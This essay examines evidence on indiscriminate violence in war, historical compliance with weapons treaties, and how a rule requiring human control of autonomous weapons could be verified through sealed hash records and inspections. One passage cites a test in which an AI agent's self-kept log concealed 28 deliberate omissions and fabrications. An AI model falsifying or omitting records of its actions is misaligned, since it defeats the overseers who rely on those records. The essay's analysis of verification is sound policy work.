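Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) examined Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005. Russian policy was to fire at irregular intervals, and some of the soldiers were drunk, so which villages they hit was partly chance. Lyall matched 159 cases of shelling with similar villages that had escaped it, and compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. Attacks fell by about 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, and deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks.

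*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, found the opposite, using American records of who controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet in 1969. Pilots tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, were already strong, so the researchers compared bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. They also used a statistical method that isolates differences in bombing unrelated to local events. With both methods, they found that bombing moved hamlets towards Viet Cong control.

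Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin confirmed this in 2018 by comparing hamlets with almost identical security scores. During the war, a computer calculated each hamlet's score from the answers to 169 questions about it, then rounded the score to a grade. Hamlets with worse grades received more bombs, so two hamlets just on either side of a rounding threshold could suffer very different amounts of bombing. The more heavily bombed ones saw more insurgent activity afterwards.

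The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and his colleagues looked at which side had control. If attacks around a village drop from ten in three months to two, the army may have beaten the insurgents, or the insurgents may have taken over and have nobody nearby left to attack. Lyall's result doesn't rule out an insurgent takeover, but an army victory is more likely in Chechnya because Russia eventually defeated the insurgency there.

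The wars also differed. Chechnya had about a million people in a small territory full of Russian troops and their local allies, and the rebels had little outside help. South Vietnam was much larger, and North Vietnam supported the insurgents. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), Downes argued from the Boer War that indiscriminate violence can work when the population and territory are small and the rebels are cut off from outside support. His argument fits both Chechnya and Vietnam well, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits two cases after the fact.

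A second study by Lyall makes the Chechen result look less like an argument for brutality. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), he compared village raids by Chechens fighting for Moscow with similar raids by Russians. Insurgent attacks fell nearly 40% further after the Chechen raids, probably because the Chechens knew whom to look for. The percentages in the two studies have different baselines, so they don't show that raids work better than shelling. But the second study suggests that better information helped a great deal, even in a war where indiscriminate fire seemed to work.

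Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro studied Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks increased after American and allied forces killed civilians, and decreased after insurgents killed civilians. They attribute this to angry civilians no longer giving information to whichever side they blame.

In wars between states, an army depends less on information from villagers. Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran, in *Targeting Civilians to Win?* (2010), compared the states that fought interstate wars since 1816. Those that targeted civilians won more often, but when the researchers examined individual wars, they found that the killing had made a real contribution to only some of the victories. An army strong enough to besiege a city may already be winning, so the correlation overstates how much starving the city helped.

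Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter examined 53 attempts to coerce an opponent by bombing between 1917 and 1999. The attempts succeeded more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

The studies therefore support the narrow claim that indiscriminate violence sometimes suppresses an isolated rebellion for a while. They don't support the view that an army without scruples has a general advantage, and several suggest that such an army wastes bombs and loses information.

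### Harming civilians and delegating are different choices

People ordered every bombing and shelling in these studies. The results show the effects of accepting more civilian deaths, which an army can do whether or not it lets machines decide when to fire. The drone operators who hunted people in Kherson accepted civilian deaths but kept control of their drones. A navy that sets its guns to fire automatically over an empty sea delegates that decision and puts hardly any civilians at risk.

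Heller argues that delegation need not be less ethical. In his view, an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people wrote, and those people remain responsible. The argument is convincing for a weapon with a short, predictable list of targets, but less so for software that learns from data, since nobody writes its rules in a form that a commander can check. Even so, a government could adopt autonomous weapons because jamming keeps cutting its communication links or because it wants fewer mistakes, so we could infer little about its morals from that choice.

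The Vietnam results apply to autonomous weapons only if delegation kills more civilians in places where their cooperation matters. That could happen on a road that soldiers share with farmers, but it is unlikely on a stretch of front line in eastern Ukraine that civilians have left. The scoring of hamlets is the closest parallel to modern targeting software, because a computer helped direct the bombs and its users had few ways to tell when a score was misleading. But it scored whole settlements, while current systems try to identify individual people and vehicles, so better accuracy could produce a different result.

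*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, bears more directly on replacing soldiers with machines. They examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles and live on large bases talk to fewer local people and can't tell insurgents from bystanders. Rich countries with mechanized armies have also tended to fight far from home, in wars they could abandon without serious harm to themselves, which may explain part of the pattern. If Lyall and Wilson are right, an army that sends drones in place of patrols could have the same trouble, whether or not a person approves each attack.

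### Costs outside the battle

A state's gains on the battlefield can be outweighed by losses elsewhere. In November 2011 American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts in what the United States called a mistake. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months and made the Americans leave an airbase. Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, put the cost of using other routes at about $100 million a month, or some $700 million in all. People carried out that attack, but the same attack by an autonomous weapon would presumably have caused at least as much anger.

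Senator Gallego worries about this kind of loss. In questions to Hegseth that his office published, he asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with autonomous weapons so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights. The scenario is so far hypothetical. A state can also lose bases by acting on its scruples. In 2005 Uzbekistan expelled American forces from an airbase after Washington called for an inquiry into the killing of protesters in Andijan.

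Arms suppliers have sometimes restricted weapons supplies in response to civilian deaths. The United States held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs from Israel in May 2024. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 export licences that September, and in August 2025 Germany stopped approving weapons that Israel could use in Gaza. These penalties were limited. The United States released the bombs in January 2025 and Germany lifted its restrictions that November, and the war continued in the meantime.

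The evidence on sanctions is hard to use. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and they would probably have done the same even if its army had fought more carefully.

Prosecutions relate more closely to conduct in war. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for four senior Russian military figures over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The court's warrants are not always enforced. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although he had been under a warrant since 2023 for the deportation of Ukrainian children. None of these warrants is about delegating an attack to a machine.

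In the model these losses are part of *e*, the harm that a state's errors do to it, and they differ greatly between states. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, so a scandal over autonomous weapons could do it more harm than the weapons did good, whatever its generals think about the ethics. China buys few weapons abroad and needs few foreign bases, so it has less to lose.

Public opinion also restrains some governments more than others. Heller describes experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, where support for military action fell as civilian deaths rose, even when the victims followed a different religion or the operation was more likely to succeed. Heller concludes that if autonomous weapons spare both soldiers and foreign civilians, voters will object less and democracies may go to war more often. He considers this the most persuasive objection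 to such weapons, though he points out that it applies equally to high-altitude bombing and sniper rifles.

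## How earlier weapons rules dealt with rivals who might not comply

Long before anyone built an autonomous weapon, governments worried about rules that would restrain them but not their enemies. Lawyers have dealt with this in three ways, which differ in when the rule applies.

### When a rule binds

The 1907 Hague convention on land warfare applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it (Article 2, in the National Security Archive's *War on Land*, 1907). This condition, which lawyers call a general participation clause, removes the legal disadvantage completely, since no government is bound by the rules while an enemy is not. But it also means that one non-member in the war releases every other country from the rules. Serbia and Montenegro never ratified the convention, so strictly speaking it did not apply in the First World War, even between Germany and France, which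 had both ratified it. If a human-control rule had such a clause, a great power could escape it by bringing one small non-member into the war.

A rule can also bind each state only until its enemy breaks it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Its text does not release a state whose enemy breaks the ban, but many governments added that condition through reservations, which are statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins. In practice, this made the protocol a promise not to use gas first. According to NTI, an American arms control organisation, France's 1926 reservation bound it only towards other members, and no longer bound it towards any enemy whose forces or allies did not observe the ban.

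The wording of these reservations could matter a great deal. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* lists the United States, which joined in 1975, as keeping a right to respond only with chemical weapons, so it could not answer a biological attack with biological weapons. Israel's reservation, in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1971), also covered irregular groups operating from an enemy's territory. One gas attack by a guerrilla group could therefore have released Israel from the ban in relation to the whole country the group operated from.

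Most modern humanitarian law binds a state whatever its enemy does. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) contrasts the old reservations to the Protocol, most of which governments have since withdrawn, with the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* traces the change to 1949, when diplomats revising the Geneva Conventions removed the general participation clause and the resort to reprisals, which are breaches meant to punish an enemy's breach. Punishing a prisoner of war for what his government does is hard to justify, because he has no control over it.

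The conditional rule best answers the fear of disadvantage because the threat of a response deters cheating, as in the repeated game. But it has two serious drawbacks. The state must keep the forbidden weapon ready, and it can use a false report of an enemy attack as an excuse to use that weapon. German planners preparing for war with Czechoslovakia considered firing gas shells "on account of a report that the Czechs have used gas", and their lawyers assessed the case under the 1925 protocol. An American prosecutor read the document aloud at Nuremberg, according to a transcript on the history site PHDN.

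An unconditional rule gives up the threat of retaliation in kind, but it still protects people on both sides after one government breaks it. It doesn't remove the fear of disadvantage unless something else, such as trade penalties, deters the enemy. Many unconditional treaties let members withdraw, so a state can free itself from the rule if an enemy breaks it, but more slowly than under a conditional treaty.

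### Submarines: everyone agreed and everyone broke the rule

The 1936 rules on submarine warfare had the universal membership that step 5 of the original argument requires. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists more than 40 states that accepted them before the Second World War, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and the Soviet Union. A year earlier, the head of the British Admiralty told Parliament that Germany had agreed never to return to unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935).

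A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was near. A submarine's main advantage is staying hidden, but to follow the rule it generally had to surface, where even a merchant ship could be dangerous to it. On 1 October 1939 Britain announced that it had ordered its merchant ships to ram German submarines if possible. The ships also had orders to report any submarines they sighted.

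Germany loosened its restrictions on submarine attacks step by step in the first months of the war, but the United States moved faster. Holland, in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, writes that the American admiral in Asia ordered unrestricted attacks two hours after the first Japanese strike at Pearl Harbor. The navy had discussed such a campaign for years. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant, had argued in a naval journal that submarine crews could not practically follow the rule and would abandon it.

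The United States would have given up a major military advantage by obeying the rules. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) reports that American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships during the war. Their combined tonnage equaled about three-quarters of Japan's merchant fleet at the start of the war. Submariners made up 1.6% of the navy's personnel but sank 55% of all the Japanese ships lost. The campaign also contributed to widespread hunger among Japanese civilians. Japan neglected to protect its merchant ships, so unrestricted attacks would achieve less against a better-prepared enemy.

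American submarine crews had trained for restricted warfare, and Holwitt reports that they had to invent new tactics while fighting. Their worst problem, faulty torpedoes, had nothing to do with the law. Still, a state that takes a rule seriously in peacetime may be slow to adapt to fighting without it, and making the rule conditional doesn't remove that disadvantage.

After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules, in part by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in certain zones. But according to the judgment on PHDN, they did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the Allies had broken the rules too. They cited a British order to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, a strait off Denmark, and testimony that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

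This is the best historical evidence against relying on universal agreement alone. A rule requiring human approval would similarly take away the main advantage of a drone that hunts trucks beyond radio contact. The comparison is too pessimistic for most other weapons, because terminal guidance can provide most of the gain from automation while a person still chooses the target.

### Poison gas: incomplete membership and mutual fear

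The gas protocol had weaker membership, since neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it when the Second World War began, but it had a better record. The main European armies did not use gas on a large scale against one another. Moral scruples cannot explain Germany's restraint, because its government was murdering millions of people in gas chambers.

Fear of retaliation is a better explanation. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. A year later he promised that America would never use gas first, according to the Museum of Tolerance's *Pressing at the Limits*. The United States was therefore following the same conditional rule as many members of the treaty, although it had not joined.

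The states that did use gas chose victims who could not retaliate with gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history, cites Italy's attacks in Ethiopia and Japan's in China. Italy and Ethiopia both belonged to the Geneva Protocol, but this did not protect Ethiopia.

Germany also had practical reasons for restraint. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not in a form its forces could deliver when the war began. At first Germany was winning without gas, and later it ran short of raw materials. Fear of retaliation influenced at least the armed forces. If obeying the rule put Germany at little disadvantage in the early years, its compliance then is weak evidence of whether the rule would have held under more pressure.

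Deterrence doesn't explain everything either. An article from the American Legion (2013), a veterans' organisation, argues that it can't explain why states with chemical weapons didn't use them in many wars against enemies that had none. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and the American general Alden Waitt thought gas was a very promising weapon against soldiers in caves. American troops kept attacking such positions without it and many died, though nobody can say how many lives gas would have saved.

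*Military attitudes on the chemical weapons taboo* reports that in a 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii, 24% favoured using gas first and another 67% favoured using it only in retaliation. Most of the soldiers seem to have accepted the ban on the condition that the enemy also observed it.

A conditional rule also requires a way to decide whether the enemy has broken it. In May 1943 two members of Parliament asked Winston Churchill to have neutral observers confirm any report of gas before Britain retaliated. According to Hansard (1943), he replied that the government would first have to be convinced that the enemy had used gas, but that he would not invite outsiders to judge. That December a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard gas that the Allies had brought for possible retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people, and in more confused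 circumstances either side might have mistaken the release for a gas attack.

### Blinding lasers: an early ban with a low price

In October 1995 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. It bans using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol because governments agreed on it before armies had used such lasers widely.

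Blinding laser weapons already existed or were in development when states agreed to ban them. A Chinese company was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes more than two kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that it cancelled at about the time of the agreement. China ratified the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009. There is no well-documented case of an army using a banned laser to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale.

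But armies gave up very little. They can still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances, disable cameras or dazzle people temporarily. The ban also doesn't cover blindness that is an incidental effect of a legitimate use. A soldier who has an enemy in view can usually shoot him, so a weapon that blinds him adds little. The ban shows that great powers will accept a rule in advance when the forbidden weapon isn't very useful to them. That is encouraging for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, but it is weak evidence about whether they would give up swarms that could win battles.

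### Landmines: members leave when the danger grows

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, but allows mines designed for vehicles. More than 160 states had joined by 2025, but Russia, the United States, China, India and Pakistan had not.

Estimates differ on how much militaries lose by giving up anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the ICRC, which was campaigning for a ban, published a study of 26 conflicts and found none in which these mines had played a major part in the outcome. But mines can be useful without deciding a war. Russian minefields did a great deal to slow Ukraine's offensive in 2023, although they also contained anti-vehicle mines, so it's hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

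Five members near Russia have left. The United Nations circulated their reasons in notices titled *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025).

| State | Joined | Left | Main reason in its notice | Does the notice mention that Russia is outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | Russian aggression, and a need for "flexibility of action" | No |
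| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Russian aggression, and no substitute for mines | No |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and deter one | Yes |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | Readiness for a long, large-scale war | No |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit "military asymmetry" | Not directly |

*Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal* points to the country's long border with Russia, "which is not a party", though Finland's notice does not name Russia. Poland's notice comes closest to the argument about autonomous weapons, since it attributes the asymmetry to "our legal and moral restraint". Lithuania observed that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia from laying mines on Ukrainian territory.

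The five states left the treaty in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made a war on their own territory seem much more likely. Russia was already outside the treaty when all five joined, so its absence can't explain why they left. They had apparently been willing to accept a disadvantage while they did not expect to fight. A government could treat a human-control rule the same way, so its years of compliance in peacetime would be poor evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

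Leaving the mine ban treaty is slow. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end must wait until the war is over. Ukraine therefore cannot leave yet. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy signed a withdrawal law in July 2025, citing Russia's absence from the treaty. Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, but the text doesn't provide for suspension. The wartime rule prevents members from abandoning the ban when civilians need it most, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Rearming also takes time for states that have destroyed their mines. Latvia had done so by 2010, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland* says that Poland had destroyed its stocks by April 2016.

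Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. Mines do endanger civilians, because they stay in the ground after the soldiers leave, but whether the risk is unnecessary depends on how much the mines would slow an invasion. The withdrawal notices give no estimate of this, and Estonia describes the mines' value as an "assumption".

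### Ninety years of wars

Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most in general. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, James Morrow (2009) studied interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion at the start of the twentieth century to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he recorded how each side treated the other in nine areas of law, including gas, prisoners, civilians and fighting at sea.

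Morrow and his assistants scored the severity and frequency of violations, mostly from historians' accounts, and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. In the 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none. He used a statistical model to estimate how a side's compliance depended on its enemy's conduct, which sides had ratified the relevant treaty, and factors such as power and democracy. Because each side's conduct affects the other's, he replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other factors, so that the estimate would not mix the enemy's influence on a side with that side's influence on the enemy.

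Joint ratification strengthened reciprocity. When both enemies had ratified the treaty, a side's response to the other's violations was 28% to 162% stronger than when one or both had not. Full compliance was also more likely, although Morrow calls this deterrent effect noticeable but not strong. His earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), also found that democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved.

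Reciprocity was weakest and the two sides' combined record was worst when only one side had ratified. This supports the fear behind step 4 that a state that joins without its rival may restrain itself and get little restraint in return. But a government that already intends to obey a rule is more likely to join the treaty, so the pattern doesn't prove that one-sided ratification made either side behave worse.

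The type of rule affected compliance at least as much as which states had joined. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, a gap of about one level of compliance. Morrow argues that this is because a soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, whereas anyone with a rifle can kill a civilian. Violations by individuals also make it hard to tell whether the enemy's government is trying to comply, and retaliation for them can destroy the agreement.

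Where commanders controlled most violations, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified a treaty and in 37% when neither had. This comparison probably overstates the effect of treaties because it includes aerial bombing, which no treaty in the data covered. The gap may therefore partly reflect differences between gas and bombing.

Morrow also found that violations came early, with the daily risk of a first violation falling by more than half within a month of a war's start. Once one side had committed a violation, the other had a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. Not all of these second violations were deliberate retaliation, but a state that waits until the enemy cheats to develop its response is likely to be too late.

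### What made a rule hold

The four cases suggest that a rule is easiest to keep when breaking it brings little military gain and the victim can respond in kind.

| Rule | Gain from breaking it | Could the victim respond in kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks | Very large | Only to a limited extent | Collapsed |
| Gas between well-armed powers | Uncertain | Yes | Mostly held |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | Useful to the attacker | No | Failed |
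| Blinding lasers | Small | Probably, with some preparation | Has largely held |
| Landmines | Moderate, and larger on a long land border | Not quickly, once a member had destroyed its stocks | Most members stayed, but five near Russia left |

The submarine case shows that the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the retaliation would hurt the cheat. Germany depended much less on shipping than Britain did, so the threat of similar attacks on its merchant ships was a weak deterrent. For the same reason, a human-control rule would be hard to enforce against a country with few soldiers, which might gain a great deal from delegating decisions to weapons and lose less when its larger enemy did the same.

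Other states can put some pressure on a country to comply. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014) found that warring states were more likely to spare civilians when they had strong reason to expect coercion from third parties, particularly democracies. Such pressure might restrain a country that needs foreign weapons, but probably not a great power.

Morrow's finding about individual violations also matters for how a human-control rule is written. A ban on fielding drones that hunt people without approval is a little like the ban on gas, because a government can decide not to supply them. A requirement that operators think carefully about each target is more like the rules on prisoners, since thousands of tired soldiers have to follow it. Even the ban on fielding would be easier for soldiers to break than the gas ban, because gas needs factories and special shells, while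 a front-line unit might load different software onto a drone without asking headquarters.

Clear wording would presumably help governments tell a violation from an accident, as Morrow also argues, but his results support this only weakly. When both sides had ratified the treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones.

### Is a treaty without the great powers worthless?

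The mine ban changed the behaviour of some states that never joined it. The United States stayed out, but it stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997, and its only known use of them between 1992 and 2024 was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared. Adam Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), argues that the treaty changed what even governments outside it considered acceptable.

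The treaty explains only part of this restraint. The United States had banned exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and it had little need for them in most of the wars it fought. Its policy also changed with its presidents. Barack Obama limited the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, Biden agreed to give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was still a party to the treaty. Russia has used them there on a huge scale. The norm seems to have influenced countries outside the treaty mostly when they gave up little by obeying it.

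The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, had a similar effect. Singapore stayed out, but its main producer announced in 2015 that it had stopped making cluster munitions. Textron, the last American manufacturer, followed in 2016. That December, Saudi Arabia, also outside the treaty, said it would stop using British-made cluster bombs in Yemen, after pressure on Britain, a member. Norway had American stocks removed from its territory. But the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have fired them in large numbers.

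A weapons treaty can be useful even if some rivals stay outside it. Its members can make the weapon harder to sell, store and defend in public, which restrains outsiders that depend on foreign customers or bases. They can't do much to stop an outsider that makes its own weapons and believes it needs them to win. Campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could reasonably hope to restrain the first group. The effect would probably be weaker than it was for cluster bombs, because a state can copy targeting software instead of buying it.

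The benefits and costs of such a treaty would also fall on different countries. Civilians would gain the most in places where members had cut off the supply of a weapon. Members that border a hostile non-member would bear most of the military risk. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided that giving up even a weapon as old as the landmine carried too much of this kind of risk.

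## Whether anyone could check that a human decided

Finland and Poland knew what Russia was doing with landmines, but if Russia joined a human-control rule, its neighbours would find it much harder to tell whether Russia was complying. A software change could let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day attack without it the next, and the two attacks would look the same from outside.

Sauer points out that nobody can tell from a weapon's exterior how much it depends on human input. Treaties that limited missiles and tanks could define an object and count it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable physical test for AI.

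A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than a human-control rule, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). A human-control rule would let them keep the drones and restrict only the software. Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, a crew could load a different version of the software as soon as the inspectors left.

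### A sealed record of one attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. The scheme uses a hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a digital file. In an example from *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. An army can give inspectors the hash of a secret record without revealing the record, and if it later alters the record, the hash will no longer match.

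Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck, and the truck's owner later claims that no person approved the attack. The record might develop like this:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31:40 | The operator starts studying the truck on a console that works only with personal electronic keys | Codes for the operator and the responsible commander, the video on the screen, and a second video of the operator's hands |
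| 14:32:05 | The operator selects the truck and orders the attack | A recorder at the console stores the time and a hash of the evidence so far |
| 14:32:07 | The drone fires | A recorder on the drone stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:32:08 | The console sends its hash to the drone | The drone's recorder stores it, which shows that the two were in contact |
| End of the month | Inspectors from a treaty organization visit | They copy the hashes and times but see no video |
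| Nine months later | The organization investigates the complaint | The army hands over the original files, and inspectors calculate the hashes again |

Gubrud and Altmann call the recorders "glass boxes" because anyone could examine their design. If the hashes match, the army has not changed the files since the inspectors' visit. The times show that the order came two seconds before the shot. If the hashes don't match, or the army refuses to produce the files, investigators still can't prove that software chose the truck, but the army has failed to show that a person did.

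A matching hash doesn't prove that the original record was true. An army could let software choose the target and have a soldier press the button whenever a light came on. The video would help detect this by showing whether the operator studied the truck for 25 seconds or for one. Similar records could have helped settle the dispute about 20-second checks in Gaza. But the rule would have to define an adequate check, and an army could feed the recorder old footage of somebody's hands.

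Unrecorded attacks are a bigger problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which is not about weapons, cites a test of sealed logs. The seal revealed none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications when the software running an AI agent kept its own log, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The glass boxes would follow the better design, separate from the weapon's control software, but the army could still leave them off some drones.

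Altmann suggests that inspectors choose some attacks at random. If an army had falsified 2% of its sealed records, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one falsified record. But sampling can't find an attack that is missing from the list. Finding one requires evidence from someone else, such as a survivor's video of a strike at a time when the army recorded none.

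The scheme is also weaker for drones that destroy themselves when they attack, which are the most common kind in Ukraine. Altmann would have such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and the station would store both hashes. This avoids putting a recorder in a $350 drone, but it leaves all the evidence with the attacker. If jamming cuts the link after an operator approves a target, the station still has a record of the approval, but nothing shows that the drone hit the truck the operator chose.

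A rule that required only preset limits might be easier to check. An army could seal the permitted area, times and types of target before launch, and investigators could compare them with where and when the weapon struck. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a related system, in which a device receives its legal limits before a mission and returns its records when it reconnects. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

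### Designs, tests and code

Inspectors could also look for forbidden software before an army uses it. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, build and store remotely operated weapons.

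Design and test documents could show what a weapon was meant to do and how it behaved. But a state could keep a second, hidden set, or do most of the testing in a permitted mode, because a drone that finds trucks for an operator to approve as targets needs nearly the same software as one that attacks them by itself. Trials at the front would be even harder to inspect, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. It adds that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess AI systems, so even honest documents may not show how a weapon will behave.

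Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force. Inspectors would trace where an order to fire can come from. If it can come only from a person's controls, through a simple checkpoint in the software, they don't need to read the code for navigation or target recognition. This would protect many secrets, but Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current weapons are often too interconnected to divide up in this way. The method also suits a drone that fires missiles better than one that dives into its target, because the diving drone attacks through a steering command. For that kind of drone, engineers might have to isolate the switch that arms the warhead instead.

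To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code at the next visit. But a crew could install the forbidden version between visits and restore the approved one before the inspectors return. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that regularly calculates the hash and broadcasts it, but an army at war is unlikely to want its drones to send extra radio signals. Every legitimate update would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to examine each new version.

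Checking for AI chips would be less intrusive. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. The presence of a chip proves little, since a legal drone with terminal guidance may carry the same one.

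### Signs on the battlefield

Outsiders can look for behaviour that people could not produce. Altmann lists reactions that seem too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Kallenborn adds evidence from intercepted orders and from wrecks, which may contain flight logs and video. He considers it strong evidence of autonomous operation if a drone has no means of receiving commands. But such a drone might only have flown to coordinates that a person chose before launch. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

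A state could easily disguise some of these signs. It could program its drones to wait ten seconds before attacking, which would make them slower but still able to attack through jamming. Counting control stations and crews would not help much either. By the earlier estimate, 13 people could approve one attack by each of 1,000 drones, so an observer would have to notice that 13 people were missing.

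A working data link shows that a person could have sent a command, but not that anyone did. A silent link is just as ambiguous, because a drone with terminal guidance may fly the last few hundred metres without a connection. These signs are most useful for deciding which sealed records to request.

### National reviews and inquiries

Governments could also tell one another about their legal reviews of new weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recall that the UN expert Christof Heyns asked in 2013 for transparency in reviews of robotic weapons. A published review could show what the lawyers examined and which limits they imposed, but not how soldiers used the weapon afterwards. A state could also leave out the awkward parts.

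A software change can also make a review out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each system with the state of its AI model and tying the review to that state. This would help an honest government keep track of its own weapons, but a dishonest one could register one version and use another.

An inquiry into a suspected breach can establish little if the army kept no reliable records. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology. Three years later, Altmann could say only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

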